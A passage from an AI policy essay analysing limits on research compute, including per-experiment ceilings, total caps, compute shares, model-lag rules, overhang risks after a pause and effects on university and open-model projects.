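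Agents do better in other tests. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, with five to seven days each. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot on a single task, in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

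Cheap automated labour favours small experiments because labour is most of their cost. Suppose the labour for each experiment is either eight hours of a person's time at $150 an hour or $10 of computing to run an agent. Suppose also that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 45% of its peak speed.

| Size of experiment (FLOP) | Cost of chips | Total with a person | Total with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
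| 10^18 | $1 | $1,201 | $11 | about 107-fold |
| 10^20 | $125 | $1,325 | $135 | about 10-fold |
| 10^22 | $12,500 | $13,700 | $12,500 | about 9% |

In this example, agents make the smallest experiments a hundred times cheaper but barely change the price of an experiment at the ceiling. A company would therefore move towards small experiments even if no law required it. The $10 is a guess, but the pattern holds for any price far below a person's wages. As agents improve, an experiment ceiling forbids the experiments whose price they reduce least and leaves the number of smaller ones unlimited.

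Running the agents also takes compute, though probably much less than their experiments do. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, a leading company uses 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence on how much this speeds up a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The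 team tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute.

Labour must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

- Capability comes from training compute and better methods together. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
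- If labour and experiment compute matter equally, speeding up methods by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour, so four to nine times more.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. Earlier estimates were far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the METR assessment, suggested that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

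Tadepalli thinks such estimates overstate AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers K times more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them K times more compute, since they would otherwise wait for chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, 55% of the gain would then come from labour and 45% from compute. If METR's 80% includes both effects, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration and the extra compute for 36%. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that limit research compute.

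This argument relies on a weak assumption, that a company can easily increase its research compute. The company would have to buy more chips or divert them from training or paying customers, and each additional chip would probably cost more than the last.

In both accounts, the acceleration comes from more labour, and perhaps more total compute, so a ceiling on each experiment would do little to slow it. The size of Anthropic's experiments is unknown, however, and if its researchers had needed ever larger runs to get these gains, a ceiling would have stopped some of those runs. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could speed up other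 developers.

### Limiting a company's total research compute

Several people have proposed limiting total compute instead. Under felipecalerof's scheme, each company would have a yearly cap. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to do safety research.

A cap on a company's total research compute slows small and large experiments alike. Using the AI Futures Project's figure, a tenfold cut would make research 2.5 times slower. Automating research with agents weakens a ceiling on individual experiments but strengthens a total cap, because the total cap also limits how many agents the company can run. If research speed rises with the square root of experiment compute and the fourth root of the number of agents, a fivefold cut in compute would make research 2.2 times slower when people do it and 3.3 times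 slower when agents do.

Inspectors would have to add up all of a company's research compute, including failed runs, though they wouldn't need to know what any one experiment was for. felipecalerof suggests checking the company's reported figure by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total. A dishonest company could report research compute as compute for serving customers, and some compute, such as that used to generate synthetic data, is hard to classify even for an honest company. felipecalerof would count any compute that the company controls and whose output benefits its research.

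Under a compute cap on each company, a company could split into two firms to get two allowances. Splitting wouldn't help it avoid a ceiling on each experiment, since both firms would face the same limit. A cap on each company also restrains only the leaders, while their competitors catch up and everyone keeps learning from published research.

### Minimum shares and older models

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that the government require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check how companies divide their compute. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since they could otherwise have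 customers do their research.

Under the publication rule, an auditor doesn't have to decide whether a project is about safety or capability, because a company that does capability research in the safety share pays for it alone and gives the results to all its competitors. But companies may keep their best code out of research they must publish, which would make that research less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and let researchers ask auditors for exceptions.

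Suppose a company used half its compute for capability research before the rule. Cutting this to 5% is a tenfold reduction, which makes research 2.5 times slower. If the published safety work contributes as much to capability as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the reduction is fivefold and research is 1.9 times slower. Either slowdown is much larger than an experiment ceiling is likely to cause by itself.

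But a fixed percentage of a growing total also grows. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, 5% of its compute after about 20 months equals 50% of its compute at the start. Gan uses the same arithmetic to show that a company that starts a year late could follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as regulators measure how fast capabilities improve. A fixed number of FLOP, as in felipecalerof's cap, avoids this problem, but an official has to choose the number.

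Another of the AI Futures Project's options would limit labour by letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. The rule would restrict which agents could run thousands of small experiments, but not the number or size of the experiments. In METR's pilot, participants with the older model worked at little more than half the speed, which gives a rough idea of the effect of a lag. If AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, the rule would do little to slow it, so people who expect a small speedup have less reason to object. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice.

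| Rule | What it slows | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each experiment | experiments above the ceiling | the size of every run, and which runs belong together |
| Yearly cap on research compute (felipecalerof) | experiments of every size, and the agents that run them | total research FLOP, and whether "customer" compute really serves customers |
| Minimum shares (AI Futures Project) | all capability research, less so as compute grows | how the company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
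| Nine-month lag on models (AI Futures Project) | the labour of AI agents | which model does which work, and whether that work is AI research |

Experiment ceilings and total caps could also work together. felipecalerof's limit on single training runs is useful partly because a company would find it harder to disguise one huge run as customer service than thousands of small jobs. A ceiling on experiments could help in the same way under a total cap. The ceiling could then be well above 10^22 FLOP, since the total cap would cause most of the slowdown.

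## Would research done under a ceiling be released all at once when it is lifted?

During a halt on large training runs, researchers working under the ceiling would keep finding better methods that nobody could use at full size. Once the halt ended, a company could put several years of findings into its first new model, and AI might improve more in a few months than it normally does in a year or two. Potential that builds up behind a limit like this is usually called an overhang.

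Three stocks could grow during a halt:

- **Chips.** Manufacturers keep making better and cheaper ones, and companies may keep buying them.
- **Proven ideas.** These methods worked on a ladder of small models, as Muon did, and a company could use them in its first large run.
- **Untested ideas.** These looked promising in small runs, but some methods fail at scale, and only a large run can show which.

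The chips would pile up even if governments banned all AI research, so their accumulation is an objection to the halt and not to small experiments. Research under the ceiling contributes only the ideas.

Untested ideas would take longer to use, though perhaps not much longer. A company with as much research hardware as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running it at a tenth of full speed, could test 1,000 shelved ideas in two weeks at 10^23 FLOP each, or in about five months at 10^24 FLOP each.

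### How large the stored gain would be

A simple model treats the strength of a training run as a product:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is 1 when the halt begins and rises as methods improve.

Suppose efficiency tripled every year before a five-year halt. If research continued at that speed under the ceiling, the stored gain would be 3^5, or 243-fold. If the ceiling halved the rate of progress on a log scale, efficiency would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year, and the stored gain after five years would be 3^2.5, or about 16-fold.

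| Rate of algorithmic progress during the halt | Stored gain after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27 | 243 | 59,000 |
| Two-thirds of the old rate | 9 | 39 | 1,500 |
| Half | 5 | 16 | 243 |
| A quarter | 2 | 4 | 16 |

At the slower pace of research under the ceiling, a ten-year halt builds up as much overhang as a five-year halt with no ceiling, so the ceiling mostly allows a longer halt for the same overhang.

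The halving of software progress under a ceiling is a guess. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists the effect of limiting large experiments on software progress as an open question. The rate of progress before the ceiling is also uncertain. In a 2026 essay on when and how to restrain AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a ceiling halved the rate of progress, the five-year efficiency gain would be 64-fold at the 5-month end of that interval and about 4-fold at the 14-month end. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research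 could speed it up.

Some of the ideas will also fail. Suppose the sixteenfold gain comes from ten ideas that each cut the required compute by a factor of 1.32 in small tests. If two of them fail in a very large model, the real gain is about 9, and if five fail it is 4. Shazeer's remark that improvements fail to work well together half the time makes the lower figure plausible. Large tests could also show that some untested ideas work. Four successes of the same size would triple the gain, but only after somebody had run the tests.

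Some of the research would already be in use when the ceiling is lifted, because researchers can apply better post-training methods to existing models during the halt. The gains released at that point would therefore come mainly from pre-training methods and network designs.

### The case that a pause ends in a jump

The best-known version of the overhang argument concerns chips. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose points out that most proposals for a pause leave hardware research alone, because graphics chips have many uses outside AI and stopping work on them would be politically hard. From 2006 to 2021, computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Companies could use all of this gain as soon as the pause ended.

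Belrose objects to the suddenness of the change more than to the level that AI would reach. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, engineers can notice and correct bad behaviour, and use well-tested models to help check the next one. After a large jump, they have little time to do any of this. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people did not intend) comes from such jumps.

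She thinks a gradual phase-out would only partly help, because the hardware that companies could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that governments would manage to phase the pause out gradually, because she expects some countries to stay out of it and catch up, which would put pressure on the others to lift it quickly.

At Belrose's rate, chips would become 4 times better for the same money over a five-year halt. Combined with the sixteenfold gain in efficiency, that would give about 64 times the effective compute of the largest run before the halt. GPT-4 took roughly 64 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI released the two almost three years apart. So the jump would be like going straight from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or somewhat smaller, since GPT-4 also had better methods.

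### How much of the delay the jump repays

A company that catches up after a halt is still behind where it would have been without the halt. Suppose that, before the halt, training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. After a five-year halt, the 64-fold jump would equal only about 1.7 years of progress at the earlier rate.

| During a five-year halt | Jump in effective compute | Progress repaid | Delay that remains |
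|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper, research stops | 4 | 0.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Chips get cheaper, the ceiling halves progress | about 60 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips get cheaper, research continues at the old rate | about 970 | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Available compute grows fourfold a year, the ceiling halves progress | about 16,000 | 3.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Available compute grows fourfold a year, research continues at the old rate | about 250,000 | 5 years | none |

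If companies keep expanding their data centres at the old speed, most of the delay disappears once the ceiling is lifted, even though the ceiling has halved algorithmic progress. They would have less reason to expand while nobody could train a large model, but they could still use the chips to serve customers.

A jump can be dangerous even if it comes late, so this doesn't fully answer Belrose. A better answer is that the jump would take time. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest in late 2025, would take 100,000 H100s about five months at 40% of full speed. Engineers would also have to combine methods that nobody had used together in a large model, and some problems, like Kimi K2's exploding attention scores, appear only when they try. A sensible company would probably train a few models of intermediate size first, but one that feared its competitors might skip that step.

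Supporters of a halt also want the time for safety research. Carlsmith gives a rough test of whether a delay is worthwhile. He assumes an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying in any year, and civilisation has a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The test leaves out any danger from the jump when the halt ends, so the benefits of the safety research would have to outweigh that too.

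Belrose expects less from the extra time because safety researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than those that existed before the pause. She points to the years before GPT-3, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her judgment, achieved very little. This objection is weaker against a ceiling than against a ban on research, because under a ceiling that counts only new compute, safety researchers could still fine-tune and examine frontier checkpoints, which are far better to study than anything they had before 2020. They still couldn't study the stronger models that would come after the pause.

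In "Isn't it important to race ahead because of 'hardware overhang'?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that racing ahead does not prevent an overhang. Once a very capable model has been trained, its developer can use the training chips to run large numbers of copies, so an overhang would appear even without a pause. They also think that building stronger models sooner does nothing to solve the problem of controlling them.

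### Plan A and the growing stock of chips

The fullest recent proposal for a managed slowdown is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres, hold back algorithmic progress and let compute grow. The project prefers to hold back algorithms because ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

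Tom Davidson thinks this arrangement stores up danger, which he calls "dry tinder". In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he considers what would happen if the deal collapsed and both countries started an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Under Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. That would make it 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year could take a couple of weeks in 2033, or about a day in 2040. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly concludes that if powerful AI is near, pausing improvements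 in software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of the takeoff, partly because companies could run more AI researchers at its start.

The factor of five is uncertain. In its suggestions for further work, the AI Futures Project puts it at 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applies to every tenfold increase, a collapse in 2033 would speed up the explosion by 12 to 64 times.

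Davidson's argument implies that a ceiling on experiments can still leave an enormous overhang if compute keeps growing, even if the ceiling slows algorithmic progress and so reduces the stock of ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A could restrain capabilities mainly by limiting compute, and adds that governments could enforce it more easily. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the project's other answer as mutually assured compute destruction. Carlsmith mentions the same kind of arrangement, in which countries build approved data centres where others could destroy them if cooperation broke down. Destroying the data centres would remove the stored chips but not the stored ideas.

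In an online discussion of the scenario, one critic suggested going further and dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which the critic thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips would then have a larger advantage, especially if it had improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 in the meantime. Unreleased research would therefore help a cheater more if everyone else had few chips.

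### Evidence from other technologies

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have caught up quickly after wars or bans held them back. The research group AI Impacts looked for such cases in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023). Its researcher examined several hundred graphs of technical progress, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies, and found no good example of a steady trend that was interrupted by an outside cause and then recovered through rapid growth.

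Land speed records are the closest precedent for a sudden release of stored-up progress. They stopped improving in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the records never quite returned to their earlier trend. Progress in optical cables fits the pattern better when graphed, but it paused for technical reasons, unlike research held back by a ceiling. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which does not suggest that producers had built up cheaper methods during the ban.

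Limits seldom disappear all at once. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban after the Asilomar conference of 1975. Governments later relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. Investors and skilled people also leave a field when governments restrict it, and demand for its inputs falls. AI buyers are a large part of the market for advanced chips, so a halt would probably slow chip development.

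This evidence is weak. Few of the technologies had a pause with an outside cause, which leaves only a handful of cases, and nobody put much money into land speed records. A reader of the AI Impacts blog made the more basic objection that most of these technologies were limited by research, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. History also offers no good match for a ceiling on experiments, under which thousands of people keep working on the restricted technology at a smaller scale. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests is similar in form, but governments never lifted it.

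### Lifting the limits in steps

Governments could release the stored gain gradually by raising the training cap in small steps. If they start with the 64-fold overhang and allow effective compute to grow fourfold a year, the overhang lasts more than seven years. It shrinks by a factor of only 1.75 a year because chips and ideas keep improving, by about 2.3 times a year if the ceiling on experiments stays in place. If governments allow the old rate of twelvefold growth, the overhang is gone in two and a half years. Belrose is right that a phase-out has to keep up with continuing improvements, but on these numbers it can do so without progress going faster than before the halt.

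If governments raise the experiment ceiling before the training cap, researchers can find out which untested ideas work before anyone trains a frontier model. The first large run will then bring fewer surprises but produce a stronger model, because more ideas will be ready to use. If governments raise the training cap first, the overhang is smaller, but companies test their ideas in large product runs, where failures and unexpected abilities are harder to manage. Raising the experiment ceiling first seems better when officials control the pace of large runs, and worse when the deal might collapse at any moment.

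Inspectors could also supervise the testing. If there were ten proven ideas, they could require a developer to add them one at a time to a model of 10^24 FLOP and report the result after each. The ten runs would use 10^25 FLOP in total, a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest run of late 2025. If one idea made the model much more capable, the developer and inspectors would know which one and could stop there. The procedure would catch interactions among the ideas already added, but it would miss some others because it would test only ten of the 1,024 possible combinations.

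Plan A would instead set the pace by limiting what AI systems can do. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would raise this limit together, at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s, when models reach the level of the best human experts. A capability limit works regardless of how many stored ideas succeed, but developers may learn only after training a model that it exceeds the limit.

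Carlsmith also opposes planning for a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He wants governments to apply safety standards at every new level and approve the next step once developers meet them. He worries that rival countries would struggle to do this together, because inspectors may have to see a model's most secret methods to judge whether it is safe. Ideas that researchers published during the halt would be less of a problem, since both sides would already have them.

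All these schemes assume that the agreement is still working when it is time to lift it. If it collapses in a dispute before then, everything is released at once. Alexander considers collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but the last of them lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

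A ban on publication would make even a collapse less abrupt, because no company would hold the whole stock. If five companies had each found two of the ten ideas, each would start with a gain of about 1.7 instead of 16. Research would also slow down if people couldn't build on each other's findings. But governments would have to decide which papers to ban, which is the kind of judgment a ceiling is supposed to avoid. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous the stored methods were. Plan A takes the opposite approach. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as letting everyone see almost anything that any AI researcher can see. Companies then have less to gain from racing to discover new methods, but every covert project can use each discovery.

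### If large training runs never stopped

If the ceiling were the only restriction, companies would put proven ideas into their next product and use new chips as they arrived, so neither would build up unused. After five years, efficiency might have grown 16-fold instead of 243-fold, but the models people were using would already include that 16-fold gain.

Once governments lifted the ceiling, researchers could pursue ideas that companies had not risked in a product and ideas that only large experiments reveal, so progress might be faster than normal for a while. They could recover the missing factor of about 16 and return to the old trend. If that took two years, efficiency would grow about twelvefold a year instead of threefold. This is an upper limit because some of the missing progress would have built on earlier discoveries, and researchers would have to do that work in order. Even at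 that rate, each new model would follow a recent one of similar ability that engineers had already tested with real users.

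## What would a ceiling do to university and open research?

Most university researchers cannot get enough chips to reach 10^22 FLOP in one run, so a ceiling at that level would hardly affect them. It would mainly stop a few public projects that train large models and publish their data, code and results. Outsiders learn much of what they know about large-scale training from these projects, so the loss would affect many people besides those who work on them.

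### University budgets in FLOP

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips for a few days at a time. The better equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Of all respondents, 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. The paper's title refers to the choice facing an academic who wants to train a one-billion-parameter model. Four H100s cost $130,000 and would take eight days, while two desktop cards cost $4,000 and would take 108 days.

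Academic hardware has improved only slightly since then. According to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, only 11.7% of the 2025 language-processing papers that gave a chip count used nine or more chips, and the median paper's hardware was about as fast as four A100s. Four A100s would need three months at full speed to perform 10^22 FLOP, and real training is slower. Khandelwal and colleagues found that default software settings made training about six times slower than the chips' rated speed implies, although careful tuning removed most of the slowdown.

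The US government's main response to the shortage is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on public and donated machines. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that its pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists one machine with 608 H100-class chips, which could perform 10^22 FLOP in under five hours, but many teams share it. Canada's national competition granted applicants 31% of the GPU capacity they requested in 2025, up from 21% the year before. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the competition, adds that most applicants request more than they use.

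A few academics can get much more. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a plan for a contest on how reasoning models work, lets each team request up to 10,000 hours on H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s. Nvidia's grants through NAIRR provide at least four servers for at least a month, according to AINauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Each server usually holds eight chips.

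| Budget | FLOP at full speed | Could one run exceed 10^22? |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a week | 7.5×10^20 | no |
| Four A100s for four weeks | 3×10^21 | no |
| Four A100s for 123 days without a break | 1.3×10^22 | barely |
| 10,000 H200 hours | 3.6×10^22 | yes |
| 32 H100s for a month | 8.2×10^22 | yes |

The third row describes a whole project, the median one in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, which used four chips and lasted 123 days. No project runs four chips at full speed for that long, so even a ceiling on project totals would not restrict it. None of these budgets could exceed a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^24.

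Some academic-scale projects consist of many small runs. *LinMix* (2026) trained more than 7,000 proxy models with 30 to 100 million parameters to predict which mixture of training data works best, then checked the predictions on models with up to 4 billion. The largest single run took about 2×10^21 FLOP, but the whole project used 51,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 4×10^22 to 8×10^22 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would allow the project if it applied to single runs but not if it applied to whole projects.

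A ceiling would hurt universities most if it covered all the compute an organisation uses in a month. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, says that campus clusters typically have a few hundred data-centre chips. With 300 A100s at 45% of full speed, a university would use up a monthly allowance of 10^22 FLOP in three days. Its departments would have to compete for that allowance, which a company could exhaust in minutes.

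### Academic methods in frontier models

A ceiling would also let universities keep inventing methods that frontier developers use. Seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from academic groups.

| Academic innovation | Year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization, a way of programming graphics chips | 2014 | negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 2015 | 9×10^18 |
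| AdamW, an optimizer | 2017 | 1.8×10^19 |
| RMSNorm, which keeps a network's numbers in a steady range | 2019 | 1.4×10^20 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 |
| Context parallelism, which splits long texts across chips | 2023 | 9.7×10^20 |
| Finishing training on high-quality data | 2024 | 1.25×10^23 |

Excluding the last row, these methods took about 1.8×10^21 FLOP in total, less than a fifth of what the MIRI draft freely allows for one training run. A student with four A100s could repeat all the FlashAttention experiments in about six days at full speed. The 2024 entry comes from the DataComp-LM benchmark, and a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP per run would also have allowed its data-set comparisons.

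Six of the seven academic methods took less than 10^21 FLOP, compared with 12 of the 29 from companies. Academia's share may be larger than seven in 36, since developers tend to cite their own colleagues. But the most recent academic method used by far the most compute of the seven, in line with the general trend, and the context parallelism team used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s. A limit on hardware would have stopped that team's work, though a FLOP ceiling would not.

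A ceiling of 10^20 FLOP would have allowed the invention of byte-pair encoding and AdamW, which Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use. People who care about academic freedom can welcome this, but it should worry anyone who wants a ceiling to slow AI, because research under the ceiling could still contribute to large models.

### Public projects that train large models

Three projects, Olmo, Apertus and Marin, would lose far more. Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, and Apertus from a Swiss public initiative. Marin, an open laboratory with roots in American universities, trains its models on Google's chips. All three are small by industry standards. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin had one full-time research engineer and a few part-time doctoral students when it began training a 32-billion-parameter model.

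*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 1.05 million GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on 1,024 H100s. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1.

The Swiss team trained its first models on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 modules, each built around an H100-class chip (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that the original pre-training used about 5 gigawatt-hours, which is roughly 9 million GPU-hours at 560 watts per module. For version 1.5, released in October 2026, the team kept training the existing models instead of starting again. That took about 1.5 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 225,000 for the 8-billion-parameter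 model.

Marin's largest recent experiment is a training run for a model with 129 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang 2026) gives the training compute as 10^23 FLOP. The estimates for the other projects assume that chips ran at 20% to 45% of full speed, the range other developers have reported.

| Training step | Estimated FLOP | Ceiling of 10^22 | Ceiling of 10^23 | Ceiling of 10^24 |
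|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, 129-billion-parameter model | 10^23 | over | at the limit | under |
| Olmo 3.1, extra reinforcement learning | 0.8–1.8×10^23 | over | borderline | under |
| Apertus 1.5, further training of the small model | 1.6–3.6×10^23 | over | over | under |
| Olmo 3, pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.7–1.7×10^24 | over | over | borderline |
| Apertus 1.5, further training of the large model | 1.1–2.4×10^24 | over | over | over |
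| Apertus, original pre-training of both models | 6–14×10^24 | over | over | over |

Under a ceiling without a halt, the law would have to specify whether these runs count as experiments. Companies could train large models as products, and all three projects could claim the same freedom because they release their models. But Marin's run was plainly also an experiment, because its purpose was to test a prediction. If the law exempted every released model, anyone could evade the ceiling by releasing the model from each experiment. If it exempted only commercial products, companies could train models of any size but universities could not.

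The effect would be clearer and harsher under a halt like the MIRI draft's. Both Apertus 1.5 runs would be illegal because they exceed the draft's limit on post-training, even though the small model is modest by industry standards. Marin could repeat its run only with whitelisted methods and the inspectors' approval, and a Swiss team would need the same approval for anything above 10^22. However, the draft's training limits would not apply to the Olmo team's largest auxiliary job, which used 4.9 million AMD chip-hours on an American government supercomputer to generate synthetic training data.

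### What outsiders would stop learning

Replication is the most obvious loss. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its gains to a new training objective, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, other teams may have built on the wrong explanation. Under a low ceiling, outsiders could still check claims about small models, but not a company's claims about a method that works only at 10^24 FLOP.

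Research under the ceiling could also miss abilities that appear only above it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that performance jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's free limit. Some researchers think that such jumps come from scoring each answer as either right or wrong, and that the underlying skill improves smoothly. Public experiments on both sides of the jump are the best way to settle the question, but a ceiling of 10^22 would allow only those below it.

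Marin's 10^23 FLOP run is a more direct example. Before training began, the team publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. OpenAI published its similar forecast for GPT-4 only after training the model. Public tests like Marin's show how well small runs predict large ones, so governments could use them to judge whether a ceiling was working, but a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would forbid them.

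A ceiling's effect on the gap between companies and everyone else depends on who is exempt. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI found none from academia that year. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, and warned that companies' work would receive less independent scrutiny. Public projects have kept the gap from growing even wider. The original Apertus models used perhaps 1/80 to 1/40 of the compute of the largest run of late 2025. If licensed companies could keep training at the larger scale while everyone else stopped at 10^22, their largest runs would be 50,000 times the size of any legal public run.

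Supporters of a ceiling can reply that much of this loss is intended. The rule exists to stop people from learning how new methods behave at scale, and open publication would pass the findings to every developer, including covert ones. That reply is reasonable during a halt, when companies must stop too. Without a halt, companies would keep learning from their product runs, and the ceiling would mostly keep the public from learning the same things.

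Supporters of a ceiling can also point out that most good academic work needs little compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much hardware ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. A university department would probably get nearly as many citations under a ceiling. But citations don't measure whether anyone outside AI companies understands how the largest models behave.

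### The same researchers under a content rule

A content rule would reach many more academics than a compute ceiling. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that only 13.3% of roughly 6,000 conference papers studied pre-training, the work most likely to need a large run. But 47.4% mainly proposed algorithms, defined as new architectures, optimisation strategies or training methods for improving these models. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts much the same work when the improvement is large enough. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the ban would have to cover algorithms for pre-training, post-training and running models. Not every paper in that 47.4% would fall under the ban, but thousands of authors would have to check whether theirs did.

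A student could repeat the FlashAttention experiments in six days, and a ceiling would allow all of that work. But if the treaty's Research Controls division classed faster attention as Banned, a student who developed a better version would be breaking the law, and so would a professor who supervised the project. Each government would have to set penalties strong enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues suggest that if severe penalties are necessary, governments could look to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for people who disclosed nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. The draft also lists possible checks on people who had already worked on restricted topics, including interviews and monitoring of their jobs and whereabouts.

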